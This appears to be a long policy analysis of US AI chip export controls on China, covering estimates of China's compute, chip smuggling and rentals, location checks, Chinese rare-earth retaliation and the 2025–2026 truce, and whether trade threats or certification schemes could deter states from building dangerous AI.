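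The conditions on H200 sales come closest to limiting how China uses AI, because they exclude military users. But they apply to individual buyers, and a company could meet all of them and still release a model that endangered people in other countries. The January 2025 rule offered to double a country's chip limit if it signed an agreement with the United States, but the agreements were mainly about keeping American technology secure and aligning policy with Washington.

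In the November 2026 rule, BIS says it may retaliate with import restrictions against a country that tolerates evasion of the controls. Malaysia, for example, could lose some of its American market if it let data centres rent chips to Chinese companies illegally. The threat is meant to make Malaysia help keep computing power from China. It would not apply to a country that deployed a harmful AI system of its own.

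The agreement with Anthropic is structured as a deterrent needs to be, because the government lifted a restriction in return for better conduct and could reimpose the restriction. But Anthropic is an American company, subject to American courts and penalties, and it was losing customers every day. No foreign government under the chip controls has received a comparable offer. BIS could make an individual licence conditional on restraint under case-by-case review, but licences are normally confidential, so other governments would not know what they could gain by showing restraint.

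## How much computing power have the chip controls denied China?

At the end of 2025, China had the computing power of about 2 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute. Without the American controls, it might have had at least twice as much. This estimate is far less certain because it depends on what Chinese companies would have bought if they had been allowed to.

Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. The Ascend 950, Huawei's newest AI chip, counts as about half an H100. Like TPP, the measure leaves out memory, the links between chips and software quality, so it probably overstates the performance of Chinese chips.

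### How large is the gap?

According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. These shares come largely from customs records.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published two other estimates. One analyst added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling and the Western computing power that Chinese companies rent, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much compute China's AI industry would need for the work it does, and got 2.8 million. The analysts didn't compare numbers until both had finished, but the second admitted to a lot of guesswork and warned that both estimates might be wrong and agree only by coincidence. Part of the reason the first estimate exceeds 2 million may be that it includes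 rented chips outside China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own data on Chinese systems as lower bounds because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

Some American companies each have at least as much computing power as all of China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's total at about 5 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000, which is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

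The controls can't explain all of this. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls.

### Why can't Huawei make up the difference?

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter as many as Nvidia. But Nvidia's chips are much more powerful. Huawei's output would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range of estimates, the figure is only 6 per cent.

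One reason is that China's factories make less dense chips. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, lacks ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines and fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while TSMC fits about 224 million with the process that Nvidia is now adopting. Epoch expects TSMC to keep a twofold advantage through 2030.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit for now. Huawei has coped by using slower memory in half of its chips and by drawing on foreign supplies, as Epoch's estimates for 2026 show:

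| Huawei chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign memory, stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) had already identified memory as the bottleneck. Huawei's earlier growth also relied on foreign factories. According to The Decoder, Patel and Kourabi's firm, SemiAnalysis, estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, which TSMC had made despite the controls.

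Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but Epoch doesn't expect it to close the gap. In 2028 Nvidia should still have 11 times as much usable memory as China can make for Huawei, and get 9 times as much compute from each gigabyte. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would therefore produce about 1 per cent as much compute as Nvidia. If it also smuggled in ten times China's own supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but produce only about 11 per cent as much compute.

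These limits come from the controls on memory and manufacturing equipment, which probably matter more in the long run than the ban on finished chips.

### How many of the approved chips arrived?

The United States has been willing to let Nvidia sell some H200 chips to China since December 2025. Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025) reports that Nvidia told Chinese customers that month that it aimed to start shipping before the Lunar New Year in mid-February, and that the first orders were expected to total 40,000 to 80,000 chips. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

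Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy chips, but none had received any. It also reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few.

The number of approvals was much larger. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data showing that BIS had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested (The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*). About 31 per cent were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all of which the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. The records mark several of the largest orders as "not shipped" (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). Nvidia says it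 has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and AMD's chip as somewhat more. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have matched Huawei's entire output for 2026 and been better than the chips China could otherwise buy legally. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, calculate that the looser policy could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Few of the approved chips have been delivered, so most of that change has not happened yet.

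American law did not keep out the chips that BIS had approved for China; Beijing was discouraging companies from buying them. The other 2.5 million chips are a better measure of what the United States withheld, but still a poor one. An application costs little, so companies may have requested more chips than they would have bought, or asked both Nvidia and AMD to meet the same need.

### Smuggled chips

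Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or were allegedly diverted by the end of 2025. Epoch adjusts this total up for undetected smuggling and down for false allegations and shipments that never reached China. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the compute in China.

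The table compares this with two earlier estimates, in H100-equivalents. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent confidence intervals.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Used the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

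Each estimate is based partly on the one before, so their agreement is limited evidence that they are accurate. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made the first estimate by extrapolating from known cases. Epoch assumes that journalists and officials detect about 25 per cent of smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion. If the true rate were 10 per cent, the total would be far higher.

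The largest case became public in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. The indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million worth reached China, but Epoch AI interprets other passages as implying that at least half of the total did. Trade statistics also suggest diversion to China. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

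It is less clear how many chips reached China through Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that BIS blacklisted in November 2026. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia catalogued the company's data centres, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or may have been somewhere else. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

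### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also use chips that stay abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed built data centres across Southeast Asia and sold their computing power to large Chinese technology companies.

Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much compute China rents from them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that American cloud companies own, subtracts what American AI developers rent, and estimates that Chinese customers could be using between 670,000 and 9 million of the rest. The upper figure is a ceiling and surely too high, but even the lower one equals a third of the compute inside China. Licence applications under the November 2026 rule should narrow the range.

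### Who catches the smugglers?

BIS has few people for this work. In 2025 it had fewer than 600 staff to handle every kind of export control, and early that year a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia. Its budget that year was about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case.

Weak detection also makes penalties less of a deterrent. Epoch reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler might make $50 million on a $100 million shipment. To make such shipments unprofitable on average, the penalty would have to exceed $150 million if the chance of getting caught is 25 per cent, but only about $17 million if it is 75 per cent.

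### What would location checks show?

Nvidia has built software that can indicate which country a chip is in. Reuters reports that the company offers it to customers as an option but has opposed a law that would make such checks compulsory.

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. A server in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but nothing can make a chip in Shanghai reply fast enough to seem close to Singapore. To evade the check, a smuggler would have to extract the secret key behind the signature or keep the chip from replying.

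It is also useful to know when a chip fails to respond. If Megaspeed's chips had carried such a check, investigators could have had a list of the unresponsive ones within days, instead of comparing import records with a catalogue years later. They would still have had to find out whether each chip on the list was in China, in a warehouse or broken.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip or what for. A chip in Malaysia passes whether it is serving a Malaysian bank or training a model for a company in Beijing, so the checks do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips remotely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) finds that most of the tools for detecting what a chip is doing are not ready. Cloud companies can already identify AI training from power use and network traffic with about 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested this against customers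 who disguise their work. Meters built into the chips would be harder to evade, but they would take between 18 months and 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough to be useful.

### Why are Chinese models so close behind?

Chinese developers have a seventh of the American compute, but in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that they had trailed by an average of only about seven months since 2023. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were four to eight months behind the leading closed models. The gap can look even smaller on benchmark scores. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, though models that are two per cent apart on an easy test may be much further apart on a hard one.

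New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, China's capacity would take a little over two years to reach America's present level.

The two lags differ because training one leading model takes only a small part of a country's compute. By the same rough calculation as in the previous section, the chips at Horinger could, on paper, finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that even worldwide, most AI compute probably goes to other things. Chinese developers can also rent chips, study published research and train their models on the answers of American models.

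A compute shortage is more likely to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, and tests of its best model don't measure either. A country with many more chips can also run many more copies of the same system at once.

Chinese developers have mostly used American chips. CNAS found only two models trained on Chinese chips among the notable models developed entirely in China by 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* partly blames unreliable, badly documented software. The reliance on American chips has begun to lessen. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. China AI Dispatch's *The Harder Half* argues that the controls were supposed to prevent exactly this kind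 of training. If Meituan's claim is true, the controls have failed to keep China from training very large models, though they may still be limiting how many it can train.

### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Critics of the chip ban say it gave Huawei customers it could not have won otherwise. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the investment firm Bernstein projects Huawei will have about half of the Chinese market this year and Nvidia about 8 per cent. President Trump defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips.

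Supporters of the ban answer that Beijing wanted its own chips anyway. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first American rule on AI chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that China would create demand for Huawei whatever the United States sold, for instance by keeping American chips out of important infrastructure. It adds that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet the demand it already has. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said Huawei's best chip contained parts it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. On this view, Huawei's progress showed a gap in the controls and was no reason to abandon them.

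The supporters have the better case for the next year or two. As long as memory limits Huawei's output, extra customers can raise its prices but can't increase its production much. The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period, because guaranteed customers make it safer for Chinese companies to invest in memory plants and better software. Those investments might not raise output until the end of the decade.

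More evidence could help settle the dispute. If Huawei had unsold chips whenever Nvidia's were available, that would show American sales were taking Huawei's customers. Company records could show whether Chinese memory makers decided to expand before or after the United States restricted China's access to foreign memory in December 2024. The best test would be a period in which Chinese companies could choose freely between Huawei and Nvidia.

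The closest example of such a period is 2024 and early 2025, when Nvidia could sell the H20 in China. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the US banned them, while Huawei's sales also grew. This suggests enough demand for both companies' chips, though the H20 was a weakened chip and Beijing was already encouraging companies to buy Chinese ones. H200 sales could have been a better test if Beijing had allowed them.

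### How long is the delay?

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that the controls can at best slow China's efforts. There seems to be no published estimate of how much the controls have slowed China. Epoch puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's, but Huawei was behind before the controls began, so the controls did not cause the whole lag.

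By a rough calculation, the controls had denied China 2 to 3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and other restricted markets had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept that share of the world's compute, it would have had 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of about 2 million. At one doubling every nine months, that is a delay of 9 to 12 months.

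The estimate could be too high, because American spending on AI has grown so fast since 2023 that China's share would probably have fallen even without the controls. It could also be too low, because Huawei could have kept using TSMC's factories without the controls, which might have given China more chips of its own. The estimate also leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. If they were renting another 2 million H100-equivalents, they had nearly as much computing power as they would have had without the controls, but about half of it was in data centres that the United States could order to cut them off.

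## How have the targets of export controls retaliated?

China has retaliated against American chip controls mainly by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs. In October 2025 it announced rules that would have given it some control over much of the world's manufacturing, and three weeks later the United States agreed to suspend one of its export controls. A target that controls the supply of scarce goods can therefore deter the state trying to restrain it.

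### Which minerals can China withhold?

In August 2023, ten months after the first American chip rule, China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, radar and optical fibre. It later added graphite and antimony. On 3 December 2024, the day after the Biden administration restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that most observers saw the ban as retaliation.

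China's ban was a fairly weak punishment. The US Geological Survey had estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium would cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01 per cent of GDP. American companies also got round the ban, for example by buying antimony through Thailand and Mexico.

China had a stronger threat in rare earths, a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the powerful magnets in electric motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven of these metals. Magnets ran short within weeks, and Ford stopped work at its Chicago plant for a week in May. The magnets cost very little compared with a car, but Ford could not finish its cars without them.

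China mines about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and has about 85 per cent of the processing capacity, according to Ekonomim's *Çin'den nadir toprak elementlerinin ihracatına ilişkin yeni karar*. Freedom Bunker's *Beijing Halts Critical Minerals Ban To Avoid US Escalation* (2026) puts China's share of refining at 91 per cent and of magnet production at 94 per cent. The 91 per cent figure is probably higher than the 85 per cent one because it counts only the metals used in magnets.

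President Trump said in November 2026 that the United States would catch up within ten months. Freedom Bunker calls this too optimistic and expects China to dominate the supply chain until at least 2030. Japan's experience also suggests a longer wait. China cut off Japan's supply of rare earths in 2010 during a dispute over islands, and Japan responded by financing an Australian producer and building stockpiles. A decade later, the share of Japan's rare earths that came from China had fallen only from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent, or by roughly 4 per cent a year. If the damage from a cutoff shrinks at a similar rate, China's threat weakens far more slowly than most trade sanctions do.

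### The October 2025 rules and the truce

BIS put its Affiliates Rule into force on 29 September 2025. Until then, a blacklisted Chinese company could often buy American goods through a subsidiary that was not on the list. The new rule covered any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds their stakes together, so two listed companies holding 30 and 20 per cent would be enough.

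China responded on 9 October with rules that copied American law by applying to sales between other countries. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that the rules covered any product in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the value. A German company selling a $50,000 machine to an American factory would have needed Beijing's permission if the machine contained $50 worth of Chinese rare earths.

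According to O Povo's *China suspende controles de exportação sobre terras raras e minerais críticos* (2025), the package would also have required licences for five more rare earths, with uses including lasers and optical fibre, and for the furnaces, chemicals and other equipment needed to refine rare earths and make magnets. Restricting the equipment would have slowed other countries' efforts to build their own refineries, just as American controls on chipmaking machines make it harder for China to replace Nvidia.

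President Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff and a ban on selling critical software to China. He and Xi Jinping then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. Euro2day's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία ενός έτους συμφώνησαν Τραμπ-Σι* reports that China's commerce ministry listed one-year suspensions of China's October rules and the American Affiliates Rule in its official account of the deal. Both sides also suspended new port fees on each other's ships.

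The United States halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over the fentanyl trade. China agreed to buy American soybeans again. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues one year suspension of affiliates rule expansion* (2025) reports that China also agreed to issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals going to American users. China also suspended its 2024 ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony.

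Two analysts quoted in Macao News' *Xi-Trump summit yields results in South Korea* differed on which government had deterred the other. Tobin Marcus thought China had used rare earths and soybeans to force the United States to lower its tariffs, while Emily Kilcrease saw both governments retreating from measures they had taken earlier that year. Her description fits the trade measures better, since China also gave up rules it had just announced. But the United States had given up a measure that it had justified on security grounds only a month before. It had already made a similar trade in July 2025, when it lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China in return for rare-earth exports.

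### What happened to the suspensions?

Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but both governments extended them. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the truce extension on 24 September. China confirmed its extension on 9 November, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS published its own extension the same day. China separately extended the suspension of its mineral ban on 24 November.

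| Measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | 2023 | In force |
| Chinese ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force, with general licences promised |
| American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
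| Wider Chinese rare-earth rules | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA that China's separate ban on mineral exports for American military use remains in effect. Neither government has repealed the measures it suspended, so each can still threaten to bring them back.

### Why did Beijing refuse American chips?

China has also retaliated by restricting purchases of Nvidia's AI chips. By November 2025, it had banned its largest technology companies from buying them. After President Trump allowed sales of the H200 that December, Beijing agreed to import several hundred thousand of the chips, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. But Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that the companies Washington had approved, which could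 each buy up to 75,000 chips, pulled back after guidance from Beijing.

President Trump said in May 2026 that China "chose not to" approve purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips because it wanted to develop its own (Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*). According to Engadget, Beijing was also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips, which have to pass through the United States so that the US government can collect its 25 per cent.

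Beijing later let in a limited number of H200s. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Those 600,000 would equal nearly a third of the computing power in China at the end of 2025. But Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending 25 October, enough for 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. The 600,000 figure looks too high unless Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters or had not yet recorded them.

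Refusing American chips weakens a later American threat to cut them off. Suppose Chinese companies want 100 units of computing power a year and Chinese factories can supply 40. If the companies buy the other 60 from Nvidia, the United States can threaten to take away more than half of their supply. If Beijing blocks those imports, the companies have only 40 at first, but Chinese chipmakers get guaranteed customers and may expand to 70. An American ban would then take away nothing the companies were using. But blocking the imports puts Chinese companies through much of the shortage that Beijing fears the United States might cause.

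Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but a government can defeat that plan by refusing to rely on the technology. The United States also loses the leverage that dependence provides if it bans chip exports itself.

The United States still has some leverage because Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries. The rented chips can be newer than the H200 and don't have to pass through Chinese customs. Beijing objected strongly when the United States moved to restrict these rentals.

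### The November 2026 exchange

The United States released its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November, three days before President Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*).

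The summit was friendly. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that AI chips did not come up in President Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

Eight days after the rule came out, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* explains that bringing back the rare-earth controls would have wrecked the truce. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told NDTV that Beijing also saw divisions within the American government and had reason to stay on good terms with the president.

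Those divisions were public by then. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reported on 11 November that Trump had approved new chip restrictions three times and that Lutnick had stalled them. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, Trump put off tougher limits before the trip, saying he did not think "you want to insult China just before you get there".

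China has used smaller measures more freely. On 30 July 2026 it warned that it would retaliate against American restrictions on Chinese robots and power inverters (Lee, 2026, *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban*). Six days later it tightened controls on drone parts going to the United States and opened an investigation into imported printers and copiers, among other measures (Global Times, 2026, *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures*).

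On 30 November China announced that exporters would need licences for some advanced robots from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) describes this as a response to the American robot restrictions in July. It also reports that Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first nine months of the year. But the rule may have little effect, because it exempts most finished two-legged robots, according to Head Topics' *China Tightens Export Controls on Advanced Robots Including Four-Legged Robot Dogs*.

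On 25 November the United States also announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods, which it said it might double if trade talks collapsed. Five days later it warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China. The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the warning and complained again about the remote-access rule. As of early December, China does not appear to have announced a countermeasure aimed specifically at that rule.

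Companies in other countries may risk punishment in China if they obey the United States. After the November rule, South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers suspended some shipments to Chinese customers, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*. But China had warned in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce American restrictions on Huawei's chips might be breaking Chinese law (Business Recorder's *China slams US ‘bullying’ over new warnings on Huawei chips*).

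China's threat of rare-earth controls did not stop the United States from issuing the remote-access rule, though it may have encouraged President Trump to delay tougher rules. China did not respond to the rule with its strongest form of retaliation. Each government seems to be deterring the other from the most damaging measures, while both keep adding smaller ones.

### Can a safety measure also be a bargaining chip?

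BIS wrote the Affiliates Rule to stop blacklisted companies from buying through their subsidiaries. Six weeks later it suspended the rule, although the subsidiaries posed no less risk than before. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive public reason for the latest extension. The National Law Review concludes that the rule's start may depend "as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy".

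Trading the rule away gave American manufacturers better access to rare earths, which they needed urgently and could not quickly buy elsewhere. But it also let blacklisted companies keep buying through subsidiaries for more than a year. Allied governments may also be less willing to make their own companies give up sales for security if they think the United States will trade its controls for something else.

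A threat against dangerous conduct weakens in the same way. In the first section's example, an expected loss of $13.5 billion was enough to deter a state that stood to gain $10 billion by deploying a technology. If the state sees a 40 per cent chance of escaping the penalty by offering minerals or soybeans, the expected loss falls to $8.1 billion and the state deploys. It also has a reason to look for more goods to withhold, since it might use them to escape the next penalty.

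Controls that are easy to bargain away also encourage governments to create more of them. Georgetown analyst Jacob Feldgoise told The Straits Times that China "is systematically identifying and controlling technologies" in which its companies are important. China makes a similar complaint about the United States. Its commerce ministry counts more than 20 measures that the US telecommunications regulator has taken against China since the Busan summit, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026).

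Defenders of linkage think it keeps the two governments talking. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the truce would not have been extended if the two sides had stopped talking. The 2026 meetings also covered AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the earlier meetings produced an agreement to improve communication about AI's risks, and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting promised more cooperation. Without the trade dispute, the two leaders might have met less often and had fewer chances to discuss AI.

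The argument is convincing about the truce, since each side gave up something the other wanted. It is weaker about AI safety, because the two governments have agreed to talk about AI but neither has publicly promised to limit its own systems in return for chips or minerals. The talks could still lead to such a bargain, but The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the chip dispute might sour the first official AI dialogue.

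The damage to credibility depends on what a government gets for lifting a control. If the United States lifted one because China had accepted limits on dangerous AI and let inspectors verify its compliance, other states would learn that restraint is rewarded. But when the United States suspends a control in return for rare earths, they learn that they can win concessions by controlling the supply of something it needs.

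## Could trade threats deter a state from building or deploying a dangerous AI system?

No government appears to have publicly threatened to cut another state's trade if that state builds or releases a dangerous AI system. Such a threat could probably restrain companies that need foreign customers and governments that doubt that AI will bring them much power. It would probably fail against leaders of a large state who are convinced that AI will decide who dominates the world.

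### How does AI differ from solar geoengineering?

A single large economy could easily pay to cool the planet, which creates the free-driver problem. Building a leading AI system costs far more, so very few states could be the first to do it. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), the largest training run of 2030 could need tens of millions of H100-equivalents, as much electricity as a city of a million people, and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

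Running a finished AI system costs much less than training it. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the same model can then run on a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The free-driver problem can therefore appear after somebody has paid for the training. Once copies of a dangerous model have spread, the least careful user sets the level of risk for everyone, much as the country that wants the most cooling sets the temperature in solar geoengineering.

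A trade threat against AI has to work before the training run ends, because Southland could easily keep a trained model in secret. Barnett points out that if Southland promises to delete the model, other states may be unable to verify that it has kept no copies. Grounding its aircraft is easier to verify, since other governments can count the parked planes, and the particles fall out within a year or two.

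The two technologies also give rivals opposite incentives. One country's cooling programme gives others less reason to start their own, but a government may hurry to build advanced AI simply because it fears that a rival will.

The harm from AI is less certain, and it may fall on the state that causes it. Southland could prosper from cooling that ruins Northland's harvests, but an AI system that its developers could not control would endanger both countries. Experts disagree about how likely that is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Leaders who share that fear need little outside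 pressure, but others may see a trade threat as an attempt to hold their country back.

Other states could find a huge data centre by its power supply, but from outside they could not easily tell whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. Responsibility is even harder to establish. Suppose a criminal in Midland uses an AI agent made by a Southland company, running on chips in another country, to steal hospital records in Northland. Northland could blame the criminal, the company, the data centre's host or Southland's regulators. It would probably start with a police investigation and a demand for better safeguards. Taxing all of Southland's exports would make sense only if Southland's government had ordered the attack or refused to act on it.

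### Making trade conditional on certification

A government can avoid some of these disputes by tying the threat to another state's rules instead of waiting for harm. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries rather than companies. To qualify, a country might have to license its large AI developers, large data centres and most powerful models, and show that it enforced the licences. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

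Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, audits how well each country supervises air safety. If the American regulator finds that a country doesn't meet the UN agency's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should lose its own certificate if it fails to enforce the trade restrictions. Suppose Midland's certificate protects trade worth $50 billion a year to it, and enforcing the restrictions against Southland costs it $10 billion. Midland would prefer to leave enforcement to others, but it would enforce the restrictions to keep its certificate. However, the certificate is worth only as much as trade with the other members, so if countries accounting for more than four fifths of that trade left, Midland would do better to leave too. Trager and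 colleagues accept that the exit of a few large markets could set off a cascade of such departures.

Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban because they cannot tell, for example, whether a carmaker used an uncertified AI system to design its brakes. Members of the Montreal Protocol dropped their plan to ban goods made with CFCs for much the same reason. A ban on selling the AI service itself would be easier to enforce. The scheme also excludes military and intelligence systems, so a government could keep its certificate while its army built the system other states feared most.

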